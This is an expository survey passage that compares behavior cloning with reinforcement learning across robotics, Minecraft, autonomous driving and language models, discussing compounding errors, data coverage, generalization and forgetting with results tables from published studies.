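The main danger is that small errors can grow. Backing up a trailer requires the opposite steering correction from backing up a car, and a recording of either one going perfectly straight does not show which correction to use. Simchowitz and colleagues build their proof on a similar ambiguity. In a simplified version, the policy responds to an error in one of the state's two coordinates by adding *a* times that error to its action. Each step multiplies the error by 1.5 + *a* in one world and by −0.875 + *a* in another. A demonstrator who knows which world they are in uses *a* = −1.5 or *a* = 0.875 and removes the error in one step. But the demonstrator never makes an error in this coordinate, so the recordings contain no information about *a*. The two multipliers always differ by 2.375, so for any choice of *a*,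 at least one has an absolute value of about 1.19 or more. In that world, an error of 0.001 grows to about 1 within 40 steps.

In both worlds, errors would die out if the policy did nothing. In the first world, a link between the coordinates pulls the error back toward zero. The demonstrator cancels this link and replaces it with its own correction. A clone copies the cancellation but not the correction, because only the cancellation is visible in the recordings.

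The full theorem applies to smooth policies that choose each action from the current state and are either deterministic or add the same noise everywhere. For some stable systems, the loss of such a policy during use is at least on the order of 1.05ᵀ times the error achievable on the demonstrator's states, where T is the number of steps, until the loss reaches a ceiling. The factor 1.05ᵀ is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200.

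The result applies to every method that learns only from the recordings. Offline RL fails in the same way even with the true reward, and so does IRL without practice. A reward can penalize drifting, but it doesn't identify which action would stop the drift. Practice or a correct simulator can provide that information.

This theorem is a worst-case result. In Walker2d, which also has continuous actions, loss did not grow with task length. But the theorem shows that low error on demonstrations is not enough to guarantee good control, even in a system that would settle down if left alone.

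### Action chunks and noisy demonstrations

One remedy is action chunking, in which the policy plans several actions at once and carries them out before observing the state again. Within a chunk, the policy does not react to its own errors, so it cannot amplify them, and a stable system has time to damp them. Many robot policies use action chunking, including both policies in the ABC project.

Simchowitz and colleagues compared methods in a simulation of their difficult system. Ordinary cloning got worse during training even as its error on held-out demonstrations fell. Random actions did better than every learned policy, because the system damped their effects. A diffusion policy, similar in kind to ABC-DiT, did better than ordinary cloning, and executing its actions in chunks of four or eight improved it further. With chunking, the error did not grow exponentially.

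Chunking relies on the system being stable on its own. A robot balancing a pole, for example, cannot safely go a second without reacting to the pole. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that in systems that are unstable without control, the errors of any policy learned from such recordings alone can double at every step, even if the policy uses chunks, randomness or memory.

The other remedy is to change the demonstrations by slightly disturbing the system while the demonstrator is in control, so that the recordings also show how to bring it back on course. In the two-world example, even a slight push in the first coordinate would reveal the right value of a. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the demonstrator can stabilize the system and the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path, the loss of plain cloning grows only in proportion to T. *Action Chunking and Exploratory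 Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) develops both remedies, on the grounds that changing the learning algorithm alone cannot solve the problem.

Noisy demonstrations provide some of the same information as DAgger without running a trained policy. But the noise may not produce the mistakes the policy will make, and in a delicate task it can cause damage.

### Twenty minutes to a diamond

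Finding a diamond in Minecraft is a much longer task. It takes an experienced player about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The player has to collect wood, craft a wooden pickaxe, use it to mine stone for a better one, smelt iron in a furnace, craft an iron pickaxe and dig for diamonds. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) trained an agent called Dreamer 4 to do this from 2,541 hours of recorded play, without letting it practice in the game.

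Dreamer 4 runs RL in a learned simulator instead. Training starts with a world model, a network that predicts the next video frames from earlier frames and actions. The same network then learns to copy the players' actions and predict rewards. Finally, RL trains the policy on sequences the world model generates, with a penalty for moving away from the cloned policy.

The recordings include a log of game events, such as mining iron ore or crafting a pickaxe, which Hafner and colleagues turned into a yes-or-no reward for each of 20 small tasks. Dreamer 4 learns to predict these rewards from the video so that it can score imagined play. No one compared or rated attempts, so the result is evidence about practice with a learned approximation of a programmed reward, not about rewards learned from human judgments.

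The table gives the percentage of 1,000 one-hour games in which each agent obtained an item. All four agents learned the task from the same recordings. "Gemma 3" is a cloned policy built on the pretrained model of that name, and "world model" is Dreamer 4 before RL.

| Item | Cloning from scratch | Cloning, Gemma 3 | Cloning, world model | Dreamer 4 with RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 97.3 | 98.5 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
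| Crafting table | 93.5 | 97.2 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 86.5 | 94.1 | 97.3 | 96.6 |
| Stone pickaxe | 53.8 | 76.7 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ore | 26.5 | 46.3 | 62.9 | 66.7 |
| Furnace | 16.2 | 42.4 | 51.1 | 58.1 |
| Iron ingot | 4.3 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.6 | 11.2 | 16.9 | 29.0 |

The last two columns isolate the effect of RL. It made no real difference up to the stone pickaxe, but it raised the success rate for the iron pickaxe from 16.9 to 29.0 percent. Only the agent trained with RL ever found a diamond, in 0.7 percent of games. Small gains at successive steps multiplied. Among games that reached a furnace, the share that went on to an iron ingot rose from roughly 54 to 68 percent, and among games that reached an ingot, the share that went on to an iron pickaxe rose from 61 to 73 percent. RL also cut the average time to reach the iron pickaxe in successful games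 from the clone's 17.0 minutes to 13.3.

Better cloning made a larger difference than RL. Starting the clone from the world model instead of from scratch raised the success rate for the iron pickaxe from 0.6 to 16.9 percent, with no reward involved. Without instructions about which small task to do next, the clone built on the world model made an iron pickaxe in only 0.1 percent of games.

This is less of a long-horizon test than it seems, because a fixed list of 25 prompts leads the agent from the first log to the diamond during evaluation. RL also trains the agent on the small tasks rather than the whole sequence. The experiment shows that practice makes each stage more reliable, but not that RL can work out a plan of 24,000 actions from a single reward at the end.

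The world model also limits Dreamer 4's practice. It retains only the last 9.6 seconds of play and sometimes shows the wrong items in the player's inventory. RL still improved the agent, perhaps partly because the world model let the policy train on the results of its own mistakes, which the players' recordings may rarely show.

### Length and recoverability compared

In the early Minecraft results, most of the clone's mistakes must have been harmless or easy to undo. For example, a player who walks past a tree can turn around. The clone built on the world model obtained a crafting table in 99.1 percent of games, after an average of 4.6 minutes, or about 5,500 actions. If every mistake had ended the attempt, the clone could have made no more than about one mistake per 600,000 actions to succeed that often, and it surely made far more.

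In the difficult system that Simchowitz and colleagues constructed, by contrast, a tiny error can ruin an attempt within a few dozen steps. If only length mattered, we would expect the opposite. Length also doesn't explain why three cloned policies had success rates from 0.6 to 16.9 percent on the same iron pickaxe task, or why Walker2d's loss stayed flat from 50 to 500 steps. It is also easy to confuse length with other difficulties, such as how many different skills a task requires or, as in Montezuma's Revenge, how hard it is to find any reward by trial and error.

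The evidence therefore suggests that recoverability is a better predictor than task length of whether cloning will work. This evidence is indirect, because none of these experiments held task length fixed and varied only how easily mistakes could be undone. Spencer and colleagues base some of their corrections for cloning on the assumption that the demonstrator can undo a mistake in a single step, which they acknowledge is often a very strong requirement. Mistakes may also be easy to undo in all but a few critical states, so an average over all of a task's steps can be misleading.

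The choice of method depends on whether recovery from mistakes is possible and whether the demonstrations show it. If they do, cloning can handle very long tasks. If recovery is possible but missing from the data, the policy can learn it through DAgger, noisy demonstrations, or practice with a reward. If the reward is accurate, practice also doesn't require a demonstrator to be present. If mistakes cannot be undone, practice in the real world is also risky, because RL learns to avoid a mistake largely by making it. A good simulator or world model is then much more useful, since the policy can make its irreversible mistakes there.

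## Which situations the demonstrations cover, in robots and driving

Demonstrations may leave out more than recovery from mistakes. A robot may start from an unfamiliar position, or a car may meet a traffic scene that its demonstrators rarely encountered. Coverage is the extent to which the training data contain the states and actions the policy will need. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), a study of cloned policies in a driving simulator, treats coverage as the fundamental limit on what cloning can learn. Rewards attached to recorded data can make up for poor coverage by helping a policy use the existing data better, and practice can do so by adding new data.

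### Measuring coverage

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?*, compared cloning with offline RL. They measure coverage with the *concentrability coefficient* C\*, the smallest number for which

d\*(s, a) / μ(s, a) ≤ C\* for every state s and action a

Here d\*(s, a) is the share of time the best possible policy spends taking action a in state s, and μ(s, a) is that pair's share of the dataset. Suppose walking straight through a doorway makes up 2 percent of the best policy's steps but only 0.5 percent of the dataset. The ratio is 4, so C\* is at least 4. C\* would be infinite if the dataset never included this step, and it is 1 if the data come from the best policy itself.

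For tasks with a total reward between 0 and 1, Kumar and colleagues prove upper limits on how much each method loses compared with the best policy. Without constants and logarithms, they are:

- cloning: (C\* − 1) · H/2 + S · H/N
- offline RL: √(C\* · S · H/N) + C\* · S · H/N

where S is the number of states, H the horizon and N the number of recorded steps. Cloning's first term does not shrink as N grows, because more data from an imperfect demonstrator only make the copy more faithful. With 100 states, a horizon of 100 and a million recorded steps, C\* = 1 gives a limit of 0.01 for cloning and 0.11 for offline RL. Raising C\* to just 1.01 gives 0.51 for cloning and still 0.11 for offline RL. These are guarantees for the worst case, and cloning may do far better than 0.51 in practice.

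With perfectly matched expert data (C\* = 1), no method that learns only from the dataset can guarantee a loss below the order of S · H/N, which cloning achieves. All of this loss comes from states missing from the data, where neither method has any basis for choosing an action. A demonstration lasts about H steps, so the loss is roughly S divided by the number of demonstrations. This agrees with Foster and colleagues' result that longer tasks need not require more demonstrations.

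Even when C\* is 1, the data leave out some of what a learner will need, namely the states that its mistakes lead to.

### Doorways and cliff edges

A change in starting states is one of three conditions that can favor offline RL over imitation. If every demonstration starts at the left side of a room and the robot later starts at the right, C\* rises above 1 even if the demonstrator never made a mistake.

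Another condition is that the exact choice of action matters in only a few states. A robot crossing a wide room can head in many directions and still reach the doorway, but in the doorway itself only a few directions avoid the wall. Kumar and colleagues call the doorway a *critical state*. A state is non-critical if it offers a large set of actions that are each at most ε/H worse than the best one. A policy that chose such actions at all H steps would do only about ε worse in total. Grasping is similar, since an arm can approach an object in many ways but has to close its gripper carefully. But every state is critical on a walk along a cliff edge, because any wrong step ends the attempt.

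If critical states make up at most about one step in H, offline RL can do better than cloning even with expert data. Offline RL can learn from the rewards that many directions across the room are good enough, and settle on any of them. Cloning ignores the rewards and tries to reproduce the demonstrator's exact mixture of directions, which takes more data. In the doorway, the two methods do equally well. The proof assumes that the dataset contains every state and action a minimum number of times, which is seldom true of real demonstrations.

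This is consistent with the evidence that cloning works well when mistakes are easy to undo, because rewards can still make learning faster on tasks where cloning succeeds.

The last condition that favors offline RL is noisy data, which also include examples of getting back on course. If the data still cover enough of the states the best policy usually visits, the upper bound on offline RL's loss grows only with √H, where H is the task's length, while cloning's grows with H. A task four times as long therefore doubles offline RL's bound. Offline RL can also join the good first half of one failed attempt to the good second half of another, whereas filtered cloning, which copies only the most successful attempts, discards both.

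### What happened in simulated tasks

Kumar and colleagues tested these predictions with CQL, the offline RL algorithm that did badly on human recordings in the robomimic benchmark. In AntMaze, a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze. In the drawer tasks, a simulated arm must open a drawer and grasp the object inside, in some versions after clearing the way. The last three tasks use human demonstrations with a simulated hand. The table gives success rates in percent on expert data.

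| Task and demonstrator | Cloning | CQL, untuned | CQL, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze, medium, script | 53.2 | 20.8 | 55.9 |
| AntMaze, medium, script with varied starts | 55.2 | 19.0 | 67.0 |
| AntMaze, large, script | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Open drawer and grasp, script | 33.2 | 22.8 | 51.9 |
| Close one drawer, open another, grasp, script | 17.4 | 20.0 | 49.7 |
| Open a door, human | 86.3 | 70.3 | 79.1 |
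| Hammer a nail, human | 71.0 | 62.5 | 78.1 |
| Twirl a pen, human | 73.0 | 64.0 | 74.1 |

CQL did worse than cloning on nine of the study's eleven expert datasets before tuning, but better on eight after tuning. Tuning meant adjusting the algorithm's regularization based on its estimates of return during training, which required no further runs of the robot. The comparison otherwise favored cloning, because cloning's scores come from the best version saved during training.

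The results fit the theory best when a script provided the demonstrations. In the medium maze, varying the starting positions took offline RL from a near tie with cloning to a 12-point lead. With human demonstrations, each method leads on some tasks, but only within the margins of error, so these tasks give little reason to prefer offline RL to cloning.

Noisy data made a much larger difference. Kumar and colleagues collected data from noisy versions of the scripts, including failed attempts, and trained CQL on the same amount of it as the expert data used for cloning. On the drawer-and-grasp task, CQL succeeded 92.4 percent of the time, compared with 33.2 percent for cloning. Switching to CQL on the same expert data accounts for about 19 points of the 59-point gap, and replacing the expert data with noisy data accounts for the other 40. On the longest drawer task, cloning on expert data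 succeeded 14.5 percent of the time, and CQL on noisy data succeeded 85.7 percent of the time.

In robomimic's dataset of paired human successes and failures, the failures did not help CQL, an offline RL method. This differs from the results with noisy scripted data, perhaps because of tuning or the kind of failure. A noisy script tries many small variations on the right action, so offline RL can compare their results, whereas a person who deliberately drops a can outside the bin shows only one alternative.

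In all these experiments, the simulator supplied accurate rewards, which cloning did not use. A reward fitted to human judgments might add less.

### Practice under changed conditions

A policy that practices can gather experience of situations the demonstrations don't cover. In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested how much this helps a vision-language-action model. They trained OpenVLA, an open-source model built on a 7-billion-parameter language model, to pick up an object in simulation and put it on a plate.

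For SFT, a motion planner, a program that computes paths for the arm, produced up to 64,000 demonstrations. Performance stopped improving at about 16,000, so Liu and colleagues used the model trained on that many for comparison. The RL version began with 140 demonstrations and then practiced with PPO, with a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object and 1 for placing it. Training took about 42 hours on one A100 data-center graphics processor.

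Both versions trained with 16 objects, 16 table surfaces and varied positions. The tests changed what the robot saw (vision), what it had to understand (semantics) or what it had to do physically (execution). The table gives success rates in percent for some of these tests.

| Test | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 78.1 | 93.8 |
| Vision: new table surface | 71.9 | 84.4 |
| Vision: strong pattern laid over the whole image | 50.5 | 66.7 |
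| Semantics: new object | 45.3 | 71.4 |
| Semantics: new wording of the instruction | 67.2 | 89.1 |
| Semantics: choice between two new objects | 29.7 | 57.8 |
| Execution: new positions of object and plate | 56.8 | 80.7 |
| Execution: new starting pose of the robot | 33.9 | 79.7 |
| Execution: object moved during the attempt | 28.6 | 74.5 |

RL scored higher on every test, but it also scored higher under training conditions, so the drop from that score is a better measure of how well each policy handles change. Averaged over all the vision tests, each policy lost 18 percent of its original success rate. On semantics, SFT lost 31 percent and RL 22 percent. On execution, SFT lost 49 percent and RL 17 percent.

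The likely reason is that practice varies only what the policy's own actions can affect. During training, the RL policy's clumsy movements put the arm in new positions and its failed grasps left objects in unexpected places, so it saw many such situations and learned to deal with them. The SFT policy often carried on after a failed grasp as if it had succeeded. The RL policy's training movements also covered more of the workspace and more gripper angles than the planner's, which kept close to a few standard paths. But moving the arm doesn't change the table's pattern, so practice gave RL no more visual variety than SFT had. For semantics, Liu and colleagues suggest that trial and error taught a way of grasping that depends less on the particular object.

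The plateau in SFT supports this explanation. The 16,000 demonstrations contain roughly 0.3 million steps, and RL overtook SFT on new objects and tables after about 0.4 million steps of practice. The amounts of experience were similar by then, but RL kept improving with practice, while more demonstrations from the same planner did not help SFT. A human demonstrator would vary more than a planner and would sometimes have to recover from mistakes, so the gap might be smaller with human data. The study also covers only one simulated task with a programmed reward.

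### Demonstrations as a guide during practice

Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026) repeated this experiment in *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* and tested whether demonstrations could shorten the practice. They trained their SFT model on only 2,000 demonstrations and stopped early, yet it did better than the published model trained on 16,000. They tried three ways of combining their SFT model, or its data, with PPO. All figures are success rates in percent, and the last three columns are averages over tests with changed conditions.

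| Training | Steps of practice | Training conditions | Execution | Language | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | None | 82 | 46 | 60 | 74 |
| PPO | 1 million | 75 | 67 | 62 | 65 |
| PPO | 2 million | 92 | 82 | 75 | 76 |
| PPO starting from the SFT model | 1 million | 87 | 51 | 69 | 78 |
| PPO plus cloning of the demonstrations | 1 million | 91 | 74 | 73 | 74 |
| PPO with a penalty for departing from the SFT model | 1 million | 93 | 79 | 76 | 76 |

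With the better SFT model, imitation and RL have similar absolute scores on vision, at 74 and 76 percent. The gap in execution remains large, which strengthens the case that it comes from which situations the demonstrations cover rather than from a poorly trained baseline.

The penalty roughly halved the practice needed. It is the KL divergence from the SFT model to the policy, measured in the states the policy reaches while practicing. Poyarkov and colleagues kept its weight constant for the first 100,000 steps and reduced it to zero by step 300,000. The SFT model thus guided the policy in states the policy itself reached, much as the demonstrator does in DAgger. Cloning the recorded demonstrations alongside PPO, which provides guidance only in states the planner reached, helped somewhat less.

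Starting PPO from the SFT model did little to improve execution. Poyarkov and colleagues suggest that a model already fitted closely to the demonstrations is harder to change by RL alone. The exact size of the benefit is uncertain, because each result comes from one or two training runs and a penalty one-sixth as strong did worse than no penalty.

### More than one way to succeed

RL usually makes a policy's behavior less varied, which seems to conflict with the idea that it improves coverage. *Many Ways to Succeed* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied RL on π0 and π0.5, two earlier models from Physical Intelligence, and found that the policies' attempts became more alike overall while the successful ones became more varied. Success rates rose from 41 to 75 percent for π0 and from 52 to 77 percent for π0.5.

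They also ran π0 up to 256 times from each of 32 starting situations, before and after RL. The SFT policy could often succeed with enough tries, and the gap between the two policies narrowed as the number of tries grew. So RL had mostly made the policy more likely to find solutions it could already produce. If a policy has several reliable solutions, one may still work when a change in conditions rules out the others.

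To test this idea, Li and colleagues gave a bonus to successful attempts that differed from other attempts in the same situation. On average across three sets of simulated tasks with changed conditions, π0 succeeded 29.2 percent of the time after SFT, 48.1 percent after ordinary RL and 53.4 percent with the bonus. For π0.5, the figures were 57.9, 71.1 and 73.1 percent. Most of the improvement over SFT came from ordinary RL. On a physical two-armed robot under changed conditions, successes rose from 77 to 88 out of 120 trials with the bonus, a difference that could be due to chance.

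### Wider coverage without a reward

Practice can widen the range of situations the demonstrations cover, even without a reward. In *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation*, Garg, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran π0.5 on a robot whose hardware differed slightly from what the model had been trained on. The robot reached for the right cube 80 percent of the time but never grasped one. They then fine-tuned the model on 30 demonstrations of picking up cubes, about two minutes of data. Afterward, the robot picked up cubes in 65 percent of trials but could no longer carry an object to a container and put it down.

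Garg and colleagues restored this ability by cloning the original model's attempts. They ran the model on various pick-and-place tasks, discarded attempts that were unsafe or never approached the right object, and trained on the rest together with the demonstrations. None of the grasps in these attempts succeeded, but the arm often moved on toward the container after a failed grasp. The model could therefore learn the grasp from the demonstrations while retaining the later movement from the failed attempts. Success rose from 65 to 90 percent for picking up cubes and from 0 to 55 percent for pick-and-place, in 20 trials each.

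The states in those attempts mattered as well as the actions. In one variant, the original model chose actions for the states in human pick-and-place demonstrations, and the policy trained on that data never succeeded. Those states were probably unfamiliar to the original model, so its actions there were poor targets.

This shows that a robot can learn from practice without RL, but the method has limits. People use rough judgment to choose which attempts to keep, and in one experiment poorly filtered attempts made the policy worse than demonstrations alone. Collecting human demonstrations for every task also worked better where the original model was weak. When the robot had to put laundry in a basket, it succeeded 90 percent of the time with full demonstrations and 40 percent with the model's own attempts.

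### Rare situations in traffic

Driving data cover ordinary traffic very well but dangerous situations poorly, because good drivers mostly avoid danger. In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) at Waymo, a driverless-car company, ran the first large test of whether RL could fill this gap. They used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments.

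Their method, BC-SAC, adds cloning to an RL algorithm called SAC:

maximize E[ Σ rₜ ] + λ · E[ log π(a | s) ]

The first average is over the policy's own driving in a simulator, and the second is over the human drivers' recorded actions. In familiar states both terms guide the policy, while in unfamiliar ones it relies mainly on the reward. Lu and colleagues wrote the reward by hand. It is zero while the car stays at least a meter from other vehicles and the edge of the road, and falls as the car gets closer to either. The policy has to learn everything else about good driving from imitation.

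To find the hard cases, the researchers trained a classifier to predict whether one of Waymo's planning programs would crash or nearly crash in a segment. They used difficulty as a stand-in for rarity because rarity was hard to measure. The table shows the percentage of segments in which each policy hit something or left the road. All the policies trained on the hardest 10 percent of segments. MGAIL is a version of GAIL, so it trains in the simulator but has no hand-written reward. Route progress is the distance covered as a percentage of the human driver's.

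| Method | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | All segments | Route progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5.79 | 3.45 | 2.71 | 3.64 | 98.1 |
| MGAIL | 4.21 | 2.57 | 2.20 | 2.45 | 96.6 |
| RL alone (SAC) | 4.33 | 4.11 | 3.66 | 5.60 | 71.1 |
| Cloning plus RL (BC-SAC) | 2.59 | 2.01 | 1.76 | 2.81 | 87.6 |

On the hardest 1 percent of segments, BC-SAC failed 38 percent less often than MGAIL and 55 percent less often than cloning. Its lead over cloning was 3.2 percentage points on those segments but 0.8 points on all segments, as we would expect if rewards matter most where demonstrations are scarce. MGAIL did slightly better than BC-SAC over all segments, so an explicit safety reward did not help in ordinary traffic.

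Having fewer demonstrations also hurt cloning directly, even when they were more relevant. When the policies were trained only on the hardest 1 percent of segments, a tenth as much data, cloning's failure rate on those segments rose from 5.79 to 7.66 percent, and BC-SAC's rose from 2.59 to 3.61 percent.

BC-SAC may be safe partly because it drives cautiously. It covered only 88 percent of the human driver's distance, and the reward did not penalize slowness. Lu and colleagues found that adding a small reward for progress made up much of the missing distance without making the policy much less safe. The simulator may also have counted some failures unfairly, because other road users replayed their recorded movements and could not react to the car. In a sample of 40 BC-SAC failures, 15 were collisions in which another road user ran into the car after the car had departed from the recording.

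Peng, Luo and colleagues later used RL to fine-tune models that predict how road users behave, which reduced collisions on a public Waymo benchmark (*Improving Agent Behaviors with RL Fine Tuning for Autonomous Driving*).

### A reward made from the driver's own path

Because BC-SAC adds both practice and a safety reward to cloning, its results cannot show which of the two mattered more. Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *DriveMLP*, come closer to separating them by computing the reward from the demonstrations. At each moment, the policy receives

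r = c · exp( −a · δ/κ ) + (1 − c) · exp( −b · |v − v_E| )

where δ is the distance between the car and the place where the human driver was at that moment, κ is how far the human driver moved in that step, and v and v_E are the two speeds. The constants a, b and c set how strict the reward is and how much each part counts. Dividing by κ allows larger deviations at high speed. The reward is highest when the policy drives exactly as the human did, so apart from rules for ending an attempt, it adds no new information about good driving.

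Canevaro and colleagues trained the same small network in four ways on nuPlan, a benchmark built from more than 1,500 hours of driving in four cities. AIRL is an adversarial form of IRL similar to GAIL. Flow Planner, in the last row, is a more complex network and the best earlier planner trained by imitation. Scores run from 0 to 100.

| Training | Other cars replay recordings | Other cars react |
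|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 53.6 | 32.4 |
| AIRL | 51.7 | 58.7 |
| Cloning plus RL, as in the Waymo study | 77.2 | 78.1 |
| RL on distance from the human driver | 90.4 | 86.5 |
| Flow Planner, trained by imitation | 90.4 | 83.3 |

With the same network, practice raised the score from 32.4 to 86.5 in traffic that reacts. That gain overstates the general advantage of practice, since Flow Planner reached 83.3 without it. A better network and better training methods can evidently make up for much of cloning's weakness. Canevaro and colleagues' reward raised the scores of networks adapted from three existing planners by 1.3 to 5.3 points, which is probably a fairer estimate of the advantage.

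Practice also reduced causal confusion. One leading imitation planner lost nearly 10 points when it received the car's own speed and steering, probably because it learned to continue whatever the car was already doing. The same information helped the policy that practiced. A policy that relies on the wrong cue while practicing soon drifts away from the human driver and loses reward.

This reward is meaningful only near the recorded path. If the car strays far from it, the other cars' recorded movements no longer fit the situation, and the human driver's position is a poor guide to what to do. Training therefore ends an attempt and gives a penalty if the car strays too far, leaves the road or hits something. The collision penalty gives the policy some safety information that cloning lacks. Practice can teach the policy to handle situations close to those in the recordings, but not kinds of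 traffic scene that are absent from them.

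## Which situations the demonstrations cover, in language models

A prompt can present a language model with a new situation by stating an unfamiliar rule or asking about a subject that the training examples left out. Fine-tuning on one task may also damage abilities the model already had, reducing the range of situations it can handle. Most experiments on these problems use programmed rewards, usually an answer checker.

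### Rules that change at test time

The slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" comes from the title of a 2025 paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues. They used two tasks, each in a text version and a version with images. In a card game, the model must combine the values of four playing cards into an expression equal to 24. In a navigation task, it follows written directions through a city, one action at a time.

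The model trained under one rule and was tested under another, which the prompt stated. In the card game, the jack, queen and king each counted as 10 during training and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In navigation, the model learned to turn by compass direction ("north", "southeast") and then had to use "left" and "slightly right". Both tasks used programmed rewards. In the card game, a correct equation earned 5 points and other outcomes lost 1 to 3, while in navigation a correct turn earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1.

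Chu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an 11-billion-parameter model, with SFT. They then gave one copy more SFT and another copy RL, using the same amount of computation for each. The rule changes in the first four rows of the table, while only the visual input changes in the last two.

| Test | Starting model | More SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text, new card values | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
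| Card game, images, new card values | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text, new direction words | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images, new direction words | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Card game, images, red suits instead of black | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Navigation, images, new cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

The card game figures are the percentage of games solved. The figures for navigation with new direction words are the percentage of single actions that were correct, which makes the task look easier than it is. With images, neither method completed more than 1 percent of whole routes under the new rule. The test in new cities has only 18 routes, so its scores correspond to 3, 2 and 14 routes.

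When the rule changed, RL improved on the starting model by only 3 to 11 points. Most of the gap between RL and SFT came from further SFT making the model worse. In the text version, the starting model already chose the right relative direction 80.8 percent of the time, and SFT nearly erased that ability, so SFT's poor performance was partly due to forgetting, not just memorizing.

During RL, the model also received a message from the checker after each wrong answer and could try again. With the same amount of computation, RL raised the card-game score under the new rule by 6.0 points when the model had ten tries per game and by 0.5 points when it had one. The main SFT data contained only correct first answers. Chu and colleagues also tried SFT on recordings that included mistakes and the checker's messages, but performance under the new rule still fell. They attributed the drop to SFT itself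 rather than to its data.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reached the opposite conclusion with the same card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They reproduced the collapse and looked for its cause. Every training prompt had stated the same rule, so a model could solve all the examples without reading it. To test whether models were ignoring the rule, they built a fake version of each task in which the prompt gave new names for the moves or new card values, but the scoring still followed the training rule. In Sokoban, SFT models did about as well on the fake version as on the original task, which showed that they could still solve the puzzle but ignored the new instruction.

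The remedy was to vary the rule during training. In Sokoban, each example used four random words as names for the moves, and the prompt explained what they meant. The model then did much better on unseen rules, and its success on the fake version collapsed, as expected if it now uses the prompt. For harder puzzles, such as larger grids or five cards, SFT also needed demonstrations that spelled out the reasoning. With both changes, it matched or beat RL. However, the reasoning came from a version of Qwen3-8B that Lin and colleagues had already trained on these tasks with RL.

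This is good evidence that cloning can learn to follow a changed rule. But Lin and colleagues knew which part of the prompt would change and could vary it in advance, whereas Chu and colleagues' RL model trained under a single rule and still handled the change.

### Why RL forgets less

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) measured forgetting directly. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks such as general knowledge and programming. They also trained the robot model OpenVLA to pick up a can and tested whether it could still open and close drawers. RL used a programmed reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no penalty for moving away from the original model. Because training settings affect how much a model forgets, they trained dozens of models each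 with RL and SFT and compared the best trade-offs. At the same score on the new task, RL models kept almost all their old abilities, while SFT models lost a substantial part. The difference was largest in mathematics.

Their explanation starts from the fact that a question often has many acceptable answers. Suppose the original model gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and a wrong answer 0.2. RL with a yes-or-no reward only has to remove the wrong answer. If it keeps the proportions between the correct ones, it ends at 0.625 and 0.375. SFT on demonstrations that always use the second answer ends at 0 and 1. Both policies are always right, but they lie at different distances from the original model. The KL divergence from the new policy to the original is

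RL: log(1/0.8) ≈ 0.22  SFT: log(1/0.3) ≈ 1.20

Shenfeld and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that standard RL with a yes-or-no reward converges to the always-correct policy for which this divergence is smallest.

One experiment tested whether divergence predicts forgetting. It took a small network that had learned to tell odd digits from even ones and to recognize pictures of clothing, and trained it further on the digits only. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so many different labelings were perfectly accurate. Divergence on the digit task accounted for 96 percent of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, across both SFT and RL. Measures of how far the network's weights had moved accounted for 34 to 58 percent. In the language models, divergence accounted for 71 percent of the variation in forgetting. The 96 and 71 percent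 figures use the KL divergence from the original model to the new one, which is the reverse of the direction in the theorem. On the digits, the theorem's direction accounted for 93 percent.

The digit task is simple enough to make it possible to calculate which correct labels are closest to what the original network already predicted. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model caused about as little forgetting as RL. Forgetting therefore depended on which correct answers the model learned, and RL had an advantage because it tends to find answers close to the model's own.

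RL differs from SFT in that it trains on the model's own answers and learns from failures. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these two differences separately on the science questions. Their standard RL algorithm was GRPO, which samples several answers per question and compares each one's reward with the group's average. A simpler method that repeatedly sampled answers from the current model and imitated only the correct ones behaved much like GRPO. SimPO, which learns from a fixed set of good and bad answers, behaved like SFT. The protection against forgetting thus came from on-policy data, meaning answers sampled from the current model, and imitating the correct ones could provide it.

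*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows mathematically how SFT can cause forgetting even when every demonstration is correct. In its model, SFT also fits the style of the demonstrations, which can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers on earlier tasks. The proof covers only a linear classifier that produces a single token.

Shenfeld and colleagues' theorem does not directly apply to learned rewards. A yes-or-no reward gives all correct answers the same score, so once the model is always right, changing it further cannot raise the reward. A learned reward gives nearly every reply a different score, so without a penalty, RL would eventually concentrate the model's output on the few highest-scoring replies, however unlikely they were at first. RLHF systems such as InstructGPT rely on an explicit KL penalty to limit this shift.

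### Giving SFT as many solutions as RL

The strongest evidence against the slogan comes from Hou and colleagues. Their SFT models nearly matched RL when trained on about 39,000 correct solutions to mathematics problems, and matched it when trained on about 138,000 correct and incorrect attempts, the same number RL had used. The RL reward came from a program that checked answers. With only one solution per problem, SFT did about as well as RL on mathematics but worse on the twelve tests of general reasoning.

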